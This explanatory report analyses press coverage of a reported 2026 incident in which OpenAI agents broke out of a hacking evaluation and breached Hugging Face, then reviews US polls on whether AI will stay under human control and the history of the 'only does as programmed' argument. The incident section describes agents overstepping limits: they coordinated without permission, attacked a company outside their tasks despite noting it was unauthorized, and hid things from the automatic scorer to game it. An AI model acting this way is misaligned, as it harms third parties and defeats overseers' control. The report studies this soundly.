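A reporter who calls only one kind of expert could find an apparent consensus that the risk is overstated, or that it isn't. Field asked experts how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while people in industry averaged 3.57. These averages are rough, because only about 10 of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a fellowship in AI safety. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and those with strong views may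 well have been more willing to answer.

The warning from climate reporting applies more directly to narrower claims, on which the evidence is one-sided, than to the open question of whether AI will cause human extinction. For example, an AI agent got out of a test environment and attacked another company in July 2026, and both companies confirmed it. An article that gave half its space to someone who says this is impossible would repeat the mistake the Boykoffs described.

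### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems in an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It did not know whose system it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym, and the models had got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

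Every major outlet reported the news within a day or two. The table compares five early reports: Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Bloomberg's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* (Metz), Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026), and Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*.

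| Report | Type of story | Key wording | Motive given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Forlini | Escape | Models "secretly broke out" | To cheat on an evaluation |
| Axios | Hack | A "breach" caused by a model | To obtain the test solution |
| Metz | Accident | Models "inadvertently compromised" a start-up's systems | To get secret information for the test |
| Reuters | Rogue AI | Agent "went rogue" and "escaped containment" | To satisfy its testing goal |
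| Scientific American | Rogue AI | Agent "went rogue" and "ran amok" | To do what it was optimised to do |

All five reports described the attack as something the models or the agent did, and so did OpenAI. This was reasonable, since nobody at the company had told the models to attack Hugging Face. But Reuters and *Scientific American* wrote that OpenAI had said its agent went rogue, as did Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Journalists added the word "rogue", which does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. Altman called the incident "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

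Axios' headline blamed "one of its models", which turned out to be close to accurate, although OpenAI had named a combination of models. On 26 August, OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a single internal research model had been the main driver. Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI had named, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

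Few headlines attributed the attack to OpenAI itself. An exception was the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who called the episode "OpenAI's accidental cyberattack", which names the responsible company and makes clear that it didn't intend the attack. Metz's "inadvertently" is less clear because the subject of her sentence is the models. OpenAI acted inadvertently, but the models targeted Hugging Face's database for a purpose, as she explained further down.

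In July the press said the models carried out the hack to get the answers to their test. An NPR explainer, WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, quoted someone who compared the agent to a pupil breaking into the teacher's house to "steal the answer key". This followed OpenAI's announcement, in which the company said the models had looked for secret information they could use to cheat.

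A month later, outside investigators gave a different account, after OpenAI had let staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research read the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly investigating how the test's automatic scorer worked "rather than stealing answer keys". They already had a way to produce the expected answers, but believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They were wrong, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

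In August, OpenAI still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver", though it also described the agents as worried about the scorer. Its July and August accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. The answer-key story was too simple, but the reporters who told it in July accurately reported what OpenAI had said by then.

Another claim is less well supported. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) ran a section headed "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". But METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and OpenAI published a passage in which one agent reasoned, "This is arguably unauthorized". Whether or not an AI can "know" anything, at least some of the agents produced text that identified the problem and then went ahead.

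Kahn and Forlini's word "secretly" is accurate if it means that OpenAI didn't know what the agents were doing. But it also suggests that the agents were hiding from people, and Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they concealed something, it was mostly from the automatic scorer.

OpenAI said on the first day that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure everything they could do. Axios and Metz reported this, but *Scientific American*'s first article left it out, so its readers could easily have thought that the agent had overcome the protections that ordinary users' versions have.

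Other causes emerged only in August. Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The company also said that its training had rewarded complex forms of cheating. An internal team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related incident in early July did not grasp what this meant. On the day OpenAI published these findings, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Over five weeks, the focus of the coverage had shifted from the models' behavior to the company's failure to recognize the warning signs.

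Reporters could hardly have told that second story in July, because they depended on OpenAI for the details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident at a round table the day before.

The August accounts are not a neutral standard either. OpenAI was explaining its own failure. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information. The investigators did not examine the company's safeguards or its response. They stood by their conclusions but admitted that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

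### Had the AI "gone rogue"?

Much of the criticism of the coverage concerned the word "rogue". In *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, the security blogger Cluley (2026) collected headlines including "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation". He argued that such reports missed the point, because OpenAI had failed to isolate its test and should be held responsible. But the word is hard to avoid, and Cluley himself wrote earlier in the article that OpenAI had confirmed its agent "went rogue".

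Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the rogue-AI headlines the wrong story. She thought basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous models lets the company avoid blame while making its products seem powerful. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel similarly thought the companies were suggesting that "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model".

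Klingebiel assumes that the companies chose the word "rogue", but it was not in OpenAI's announcement. He has a better case about the grammar. In the announcement, the models are the subjects of "identified", "exploited" and "searched", while OpenAI mostly investigated, patched and improved. Journalists who followed that wording closely would have written a story about the models even without the word "rogue".

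Some critics objected to how the press dramatised the event. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport picked out the *Wall Street Journal*'s phrase "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and an Associated Press remark that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, "did warn us". Karl Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, called the coverage "sweaty", although he found the breach itself fascinating.

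The most dramatic language came after the August reports. According to *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of agent "civilizations", called the shutdown of agents a kind of death, and compared one agent to Alexander the Great. Patel didn't invent all of this language. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, also wrote of "sacrificial" agents, but he put the word in quotation marks and explained that these agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the others.

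Critics who blame only the missing safeguards also leave something out, because the missing safeguards don't explain why the models attacked a company that was not one of their assigned targets. The writer and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, whom Cluley quotes, said that people who talk of rogue models leave out that OpenAI removed its "cybersecurity blocks" and ran the test on a machine with a live network connection. OpenAI had relaxed the blocks, which explains why the models were willing to hack the targets they were given. But the connection was supposed to allow only the installation of software, so the company had tried to isolate the test, though not well enough.

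Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, a follow-up to the magazine's own rogue-AI story, asked experts whether "rogue" was the right word. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said it wasn't: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model had malicious goals of its own. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. The August findings support Hobbhahn. OpenAI itself wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed", which doesn't fit Woodward's account but doesn't describe a rebellion either.

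"Escaped" needs a similar qualification. *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, counts the incident as an early case of AI going rogue because no human knew of it or approved it. But the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers, so the company could still turn them off, and it did. This was not a full loss of control, but it was still a serious lapse. The attack on Hugging Face was under way by 11 July and OpenAI's security alert came on the 19th, so for more than a week the people who could have stopped the agents didn't know they needed to.

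This mixture let people find both exaggeration and understatement in the same coverage. Readers who pictured a machine in revolt overestimated what had happened, while those who had heard it was a publicity stunt greatly underestimated it, since Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI came forward. Straight Arrow's headline presented "publicity stunt" and "mea culpa" as equally plausible. The break-in was real, though OpenAI may well have written its announcement with its reputation in mind. A member of the investigating team, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

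Journalists kept using the word "rogue" for later disclosures. Common Dreams, an American news site, relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website months before the Hugging Face breach and that the company had kept this from the public. Common Dreams wrote that the agents "went rogue", but this time the article was mostly about what OpenAI had concealed.

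## How many people expect AI to stay under human control?

The best evidence, from 2025, suggests that most Americans do not assume AI will stay under human control. At least six pollsters published national surveys on AI in the United States in September and early October 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and a series of warnings from people inside AI companies. They asked whether people were afraid, what the government should do and how fast development should go, but not whether people expected humans to keep control.

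### The questions that come closest

For its 2025 report *AI*, the American polling company Gallup asked adults to choose between two descriptions of AI. In one, AI is "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", and people will learn to use it to improve their lives. In the other, it is "very different" from earlier technology and "threatens to harm humans and society". Each description got 49 percent, which looks like a measure of how many people expect AI to stay under human control.

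Each description combines claims about how new AI is, whether it does good and whether people will control it. A programmer who thinks AI is unlike anything before it, but also controllable and wonderful, agrees with part of each description. A warehouse worker who expects her managers to replace her with AI would probably choose the threatening description, even if she has no doubt that people will control it. Someone who chooses the reassuring description may be thinking of today's chatbots and have no view about later systems. The share of people who expect lasting control could therefore be higher or lower than 49 percent.

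Yahoo and the polling company YouGov asked a more direct question a few months later. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults between 23 and 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* reports how many respondents called each of five predictions somewhat or very likely.

| Prediction | Somewhat or very likely |
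|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it any more | 63% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will become so advanced that it helps solve problems like cancer and climate change | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

If 63 percent thought people were likely to lose control of AI, at most 37 percent could have been confident that people would keep it. The true share is probably lower, because the 37 percent includes anyone who was unsure. On other AI questions in the same survey, as many as 24 percent chose "not sure". Some people may also have called loss of control unlikely because they doubt AI will ever be that advanced, rather than because they believe people could control it if it were.

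However, the other answers are a reason to treat the 63 percent with caution. Majorities called all five predictions likely, although some of them are hard to reconcile. If the same people answered every item, at least 24 percent said both that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and that it would probably become too advanced to control:

61 + 63 − 100 = 24

Those two answers can be consistent, since a system no cleverer than a person might still escape control by being fast or by running in thousands of copies. But some respondents were probably agreeing with whatever they were shown, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. YouGov's five predictions did not include people keeping control of AI. If they had, a majority might have called that likely too.

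The order of the questions may also have made answers more pessimistic. Before making these predictions, respondents answered questions about whether they had mistaken AI content for something real and whether they could ever have a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Those questions could easily make AI seem more unsettling.

In a survey from the same month, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, found that a majority of 2,000 American adults believed superhuman AI would be developed. A few weeks later, however, 61 percent of respondents told YouGov that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence. The simplest explanation for the difference is that many people have no firm view, though the institute campaigns on this subject and its wording may have affected the answers. The subordination belief is about AI "whatever it becomes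 able to do", so people who have not decided what AI will be able to do may not have decided whether they hold that belief.

### Why people rejected the warning about extinction

People can also express the belief without a pollster suggesting it. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that researchers and executives had signed. In the first survey, 59 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority and 26 percent disagreed. The organisation also asked a new sample to explain their answers in their own words, and reported the results in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. In this sample 31.2 percent disagreed, and the researchers sorted their comments into themes.

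| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

A comment could count towards more than one theme. The share of the whole sample that disagreed with the statement and mentioned human control was

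0.312 × 0.088 ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7 percent. The number of people was small as well. Rethink Priorities mentions that the 0.6 percent in the last row was two respondents, so there must have been roughly 330 people who disagreed, of whom about 30 mentioned control.

All three versions of the subordination belief appear in respondents' comments. One respondent saw AI as subordinate by nature, writing that "It will only do as programed". Another expected engineering to keep AI under control because it "should be easy to program to act in responsible ways". A third thought there was no danger as long as AI was regulated. Rethink Priorities found that more comments treated control as a necessary feature of AI than relied on regulation.

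More than 2.7 percent of Americans may hold the belief. Respondents were explaining why they disagreed with a statement, and they needed only one reason. Because the statement compared AI with other global threats, someone who thinks anyone can switch off a computer might still write that climate change is more urgent. People also tend not to mention what they take for granted. For example, few people would say they aren't afraid of their car because it has no wishes of its own.

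The coding also left some people out. Rethink Priorities did not formally code the comments of people who agreed with the statement, and some of them may expect AI to remain perfectly obedient but fear what its owners will do with it. One person whose comment was under "AI won't cause extinction" called AI "a tool that can be used for harm", which is close to the subordination belief but doesn't count towards the 8.8 percent.

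A few of the comments counted under "control" don't go as far as saying that AI will stay under human control. "As long as AI is handled correctly," for example, states a condition without predicting that anyone will meet it. Even so, 2.7 percent is much closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many people hold the belief. The number can be much larger when a pollster offers people a reassuring description and they only have to choose it, as 49 percent did in Gallup's poll.

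### What Americans feared in autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Because the question included the words "could potentially", people could be concerned even if they thought the danger very unlikely.

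Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater worry for 52 percent and autonomous agents for 33 percent, while 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen and 12 percent gave no opinion. At least 40 percent of the sample (73 minus 33) were therefore concerned about human survival but didn't name autonomous agents as the greater worry, so the 73 percent can't be read as the share of Americans who expect AI to escape control.

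A person can fear terrorists with AI slightly more than AI agents acting alone and still expect both, so the 52 percent is not the share who expect AI to stay under control. The level of concern about autonomous AI depends heavily on whether people have to choose between the two threats. When Quinnipiac made them choose, autonomous AI looked like the concern of a third of the country. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a CBS/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using the models to do harm.

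*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, also used a forced choice. It asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards the economy. Choosing the economy doesn't necessarily mean expecting AI to stay under control. Those voters may trust people to control AI, or they may expect to lose their jobs long before anyone loses control of it.

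Politico's poll comes closest to a forecast among the autumn surveys, although it asked about extinction rather than control. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. *Poll* (2026), an article on the conservative news site The Blaze, reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Politico added these together and reported that 63 percent of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

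That is the same percentage as in the Yahoo/YouGov question about control, but the YouGov respondents called an event likely, while more than two-fifths of Politico's 63 percent saw only a moderate risk. One person may take "moderate" to mean one chance in three and another one in fifty. Only 17 percent of the sample were nearly certain that AI would destroy humanity. The question also left open how that might happen, so someone imagining a reckless general using an AI that obeys orders could have given any of these answers.

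Politico also asked people whether they thought staff at AI laboratories believed their own warnings that AI could kill everyone or issued them as marketing. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic over artificial intelligence is spreading worldwide"), a Romanian report on the poll, people in all six countries surveyed tended to think the warnings were sincere. Americans who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 were more likely than Kamala Harris's voters to call them marketing. The public apparently doesn't usually share the cynical view of company warnings that is common among commentators. But people who think the warnings are sincere don't necessarily agree with them, and the question was about staff in general, so the answers don't show what people think of chief executives.

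Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two results are compatible if people believe that researchers are frightened but doubt that the companies employing them will act.

### What Americans want

The most quoted number about human control comes from a question about what people want. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked how important it was for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Fortune ran the same Associated Press story as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and its headline included the claim that 8 in 10 "want the government to keep it under human control".

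The headline is a fair summary, but it says nothing about how many people expect the government to succeed. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the 8 in 10 and the 63 percent from Yahoo/YouGov described the same group of people, although the polls were about a year apart. Then at least 43 percent of Americans would both want control and think they were likely to lose it:

80 + 63 − 100 = 43

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its story, may be one of them. He mentioned *The Terminator*, said he didn't know where AI would end up, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He was talking about his own lack of influence, and he mainly feared for his job.

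Other preference questions get similarly large majorities. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In a Gallup poll, 9 percent wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer safety rules, and 11 percent were unsure, which leaves about 80 percent in favour of keeping the rules. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September 2026. In that survey, 73 percent prioritised safe and responsible development over staying ahead of other countries, while 23 percent prioritised staying ahead.

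These majorities shrink when people have to give something up. When Politico asked Americans to choose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks and continuing for the benefits, 48 percent chose the pause, 31 percent chose to continue and 22 percent didn't know. The Associated Press question about "human control" involved no such trade-off, so the majority support for it is unsurprising.

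### Do people trust those who would keep control?

Some people expect governments and companies to keep AI under human control. This version of the belief is the easiest to test because pollsters often ask about confidence in institutions. It has little support in the United States.

In a poll from 13 to 15 May 2026, CBS News found that two-thirds of Americans did not think government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately. Most people in every age group and at every education level shared this doubt. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2026 that they had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Fifty-nine percent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop it responsibly.

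Both pollsters asked about more than loss of control. Someone who says the government won't ensure appropriate use of AI may be thinking of cheating in schools, and could still be sure that the army would switch off a dangerous system. They might also trust courts, foreign governments or engineers. But people who think the government can't regulate AI would find it hard to believe that government policy will keep it under control. In these polls, that leaves at most about a third of Americans who could easily believe it will.

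Together with the preference questions, these answers show that most Americans want independent safety standards but doubt that their government can regulate AI at all. The 8 in 10 figure is therefore not a sign of confidence in the government.

### Sorting the questions

The table sorts the main questions by whether they measured expectations, preferences or worry. When a news outlet or university reported someone else's poll, the table lists both sources.

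| Poll | Subject of the question | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, in Android Central, October 2025 | AI becomes too advanced to control | 63% likely | Expectation |
| Gallup, 2025 | AI is one more technology to learn to use, or a new threat | 49% each | Expectation, mixed with judgements of novelty and benefit |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI will be developed | Majority yes | Expectation, about capability |
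| Politico, in The Blaze, September 2026 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate | Expectation, about extinction |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Government policy will ensure appropriate use | Two-thirds no | Expectation, about institutions |
| Pew, in University of Georgia, 2026 | Confidence in government to regulate AI | 67% little or none | Expectation, about institutions |
| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | Importance of government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important | Preference |
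| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards | 86% support | Preference |
| Politico, in The Blaze, September 2026 | Pause development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue | Preference |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times, September 2026 | Safety or staying ahead of other countries | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead | Preference |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Extinction risk should be a global priority | 59% agree | Preference |
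| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Threat to human survival | 73% concerned | Worry |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | People using AI to do harm, or autonomous agents | 52% people, 33% agents | Worry |
| CBS News, September 2026 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worry | Worry |

The Yahoo/YouGov question is the only one in the table that calls for a forecast about human control, and the only one where a yes would directly contradict the subordination belief. The extinction statement was about priorities, though people often cite it as evidence of what the public expects. A person could support making extinction risk a global priority because she thought doing so would keep AI under control.

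### Differences by use, age and party

How often people use AI makes the largest difference in Gallup's survey. Seventy-one percent of those who used generative AI every day chose the reassuring description, compared with 35 percent of those who never used it. People who never used it were 41 percent of the sample, so for the total to reach 49 percent, the average among everyone who used it at all must have been about 59 percent:

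(0.49 − 0.41 × 0.35) / 0.59 ≈ 0.59

People who use AI daily are much more relaxed about it than those who use it occasionally. Gallup suggests that acceptance may grow as more people use AI. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made a similar argument about the Politico results. According to the Romanian report, he told reporters that people had heard many frightening stories about the future but had not felt the benefits.

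The gap could equally arise because people who already think AI is harmful avoid it. Gallup found that 64 percent of adults planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible. A single survey can't separate the two explanations. People who use a chatbot every day also learn that today's chatbots do roughly what they're asked, which is some evidence about current systems but not much about a later one that could do far more.

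Using AI more does not seem to make young people less worried about it. Adults under 30 use generative AI the most in Gallup's survey, with 43 percent using it at least weekly, compared with 19 percent of the oldest group. The Associated Press found that people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than people aged 60 or older, and Gallup found little difference by age in the choice between its two descriptions. Young people may have other reasons to worry, such as a longer future and careers that have barely started.

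Party matters less for the most extreme forecast than for almost anything else. In Politico's poll, 17 percent of Trump voters and 17 percent of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The groups differed on the less certain answers, and in total 61 percent of Trump voters and 72 percent of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. The gap is wider on how serious or urgent the matter is:

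- YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.
- About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told the Associated Press that AI was developing too fast.
- Fifty-eight percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters wanted a pause in Politico's poll.

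Republicans may have given calmer answers because they trust the technology more, or because they are reluctant to agree with a demand for regulation that Trump has rejected. Their answers therefore don't show that more of them expect AI to stay under control. When Gallup asked about keeping safety rules, without naming a politician, the parties were fairly close, with 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans in favour. Majorities of both parties also told the Associated Press that human control was important.

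In the Pew study, Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. In the CBS poll from May, most Democrats expected policy to fail, while Republicans were divided. Because a Republican is president, these answers may partly reflect opinions of Trump, and they might reverse after an election even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

Press coverage doesn't match these differences in any simple way. In the 27-country count, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in a larger share of their articles about harm than left-leaning outlets did, but Republican voters are no more worried than Democrats.

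### Other countries

Politico polled people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. According to Digi24, more than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The share was close to two-thirds in the United States, about the same as in France, Britain and Canada, and lower in Germany and Spain.

About half of adults in each country wanted to pause AI development, from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, while 30 to 40 percent wanted to continue. In Britain and Canada, 53 percent said they would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety.

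Polls about worry reveal little about whether people expect AI to stay under control. Nearly two-thirds of British people, for example, see at least a moderate risk of extinction from AI, and about half want a pause, but neither answer shows whether they fear an AI that nobody can stop or people who misuse one that obeys them. Asking the British YouGov's question from October 2025 would be more useful than running more polls about worry.

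All six countries are rich Western democracies, and in all but Spain, at least a third of adults rarely or never used AI. The results can't represent Asia, where people may have used different products and heard different arguments. Even within Europe, Germany and Britain differ too much for anyone to infer Sweden's answer from theirs.

### Do most people assume that AI will stay a tool?

What Americans tell pollsters does not support the claim, sometimes made by people who worry about AI, that nearly everyone assumes it will always be a tool. The figure most favourable to that claim is Gallup's 49 percent, which counts everyone who thinks AI is ordinary technology that people will learn to use, whether or not they have considered a much more capable system. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, at most 37 percent of respondents could hold this view. That poll was taken nine months before the Hugging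 Face breach, so coverage of the breach can't explain the result.

The claim could be true in a weaker sense. People often act on assumptions they haven't thought about, and a survey question makes them think. Someone who plans their career and pension as though people will always run things may still answer "somewhat likely" when a pollster mentions losing control, then soon forget the question. Polls are poor at detecting this kind of assumption. Some people stated it outright in the comments that Rethink Priorities collected, but those comments can't show how many others rely on it without saying so.

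The claim also fits some groups better than others. Among daily users of generative AI, 71 percent chose Gallup's reassuring description. But few people use it daily. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 58 percent of adults had ever used a chatbot and 11 percent of those used one every day, or about 6 percent of all adults. Daily users are probably much more common among the people that technology workers and journalists meet, who could easily lead them to think everyone is as confident.

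A better poll would ask people to suppose that AI has become more capable than humans at almost everything, and then ask whether people could still shut it down. A random half of the sample would see the statement "people will keep control" and the other half "people will lose control", which would show how much the answers reflect a tendency to agree with any statement. A follow-up could ask those who expect control to last whether they are relying on the nature of the machine, its engineers or the law. Until pollsters do this, the American evidence supports only the conclusion that confidence in lasting human control is a minority view, held by perhaps a quarter to a third of adults, and that many of the rest are undecided.

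## Why do people expect AI to stay subordinate, and are their reasons sound?

The fullest record of why people expect AI to stay under control comes from comments Rethink Priorities collected in 2023 about the extinction statement. It recruited 1,101 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid survey-takers, and 342 of them disagreed with the statement. Those 342 had a median age of 30, and the researchers did not weight the sample to match the population. The comments are therefore better evidence of what reasons people have than of how common each reason is.

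Some respondents thought that AI does only what people program it to do, or that people can switch it off. Others wrote that it has no consciousness or wishes, has no body, depends on people, or will be harmless as long as governments regulate it. Each reason deserves a better defence than respondents could give in a line or two of a survey.

### "It will only do as programed"

The respondent's view quoted above, that a machine does only what its programmers tell it to do, is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform.

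The mathematician Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact also sees at once everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every line of a program and still not know what it will do. Turing also proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, and he expected that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

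A machine can surprise people and still be under their control. The answer to a long sum may surprise someone using a calculator, but she can still put the calculator away. Turing's point about teaching goes further, because a teacher who can't see the pupil's rules can't simply find and remove a bad one.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked the belief that machines will stay subordinate and wanted readers to reject it completely. He wrote that the man in the street assumes a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and therefore concludes that it "must remain continually subject to man".

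Wiener's evidence came from programs that played draughts. The simplest kind gave fixed weights to things such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then chose the move with the best total. A learning program also reviewed its past games and adjusted the weights to best fit its wins. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines had escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

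Arthur Samuel of IBM, the best-known of those programmers, replied in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or lesser ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

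Both men were partly right. Samuel had chosen the program's only purpose, winning at draughts, and the method by which it learned. But he couldn't foresee its moves, or he would not have lost. Samuel took control to mean that the machine's goals came from a person, while Wiener took it to mean that a person could understand what the machine was doing in time to intervene. Wiener's sense is closer to what matters for loss of control, although his example was weak, since Samuel could have stopped the game at any time.

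Samuel held to his view. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he praised an earlier paper by Wiener as "level-headed" and contrasted it with the *Science* article. Journalists repeated the idea. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964), Gilbert Burck told *Fortune*'s readers that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". The idea still has defenders. *No Ghost in the Machine*, in *The American Scholar*, uses as a heading Lovelace's phrase about what we know how to order a machine to perform.

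Modern AI makes the claim harder to defend. Suppose a programmer writes a customer-service program with the line "if the order is more than 30 days old, refuse the refund". Anyone can read that rule, and changing the 30 to a 60 changes the policy. A chatbot built on a language model contains no such line. It contains billions of numbers, called weights, which mostly start out random. Developers show the model a piece of text with the next word hidden, and it gives each possible word a probability. Training software then measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly:

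new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope is how fast the error would rise if that weight were increased. If a larger weight would make the prediction worse, the rule reduces the weight. The software repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers or on whether it completed a task.

Samuel's argument is still true of the arithmetic, because the computer carries out each multiplication exactly as instructed. But people wrote the procedure that finds the weights, not the weights themselves. If they dislike how the chatbot handles refunds, they can add an instruction or retrain it, and then they have to test whether its behaviour has changed.

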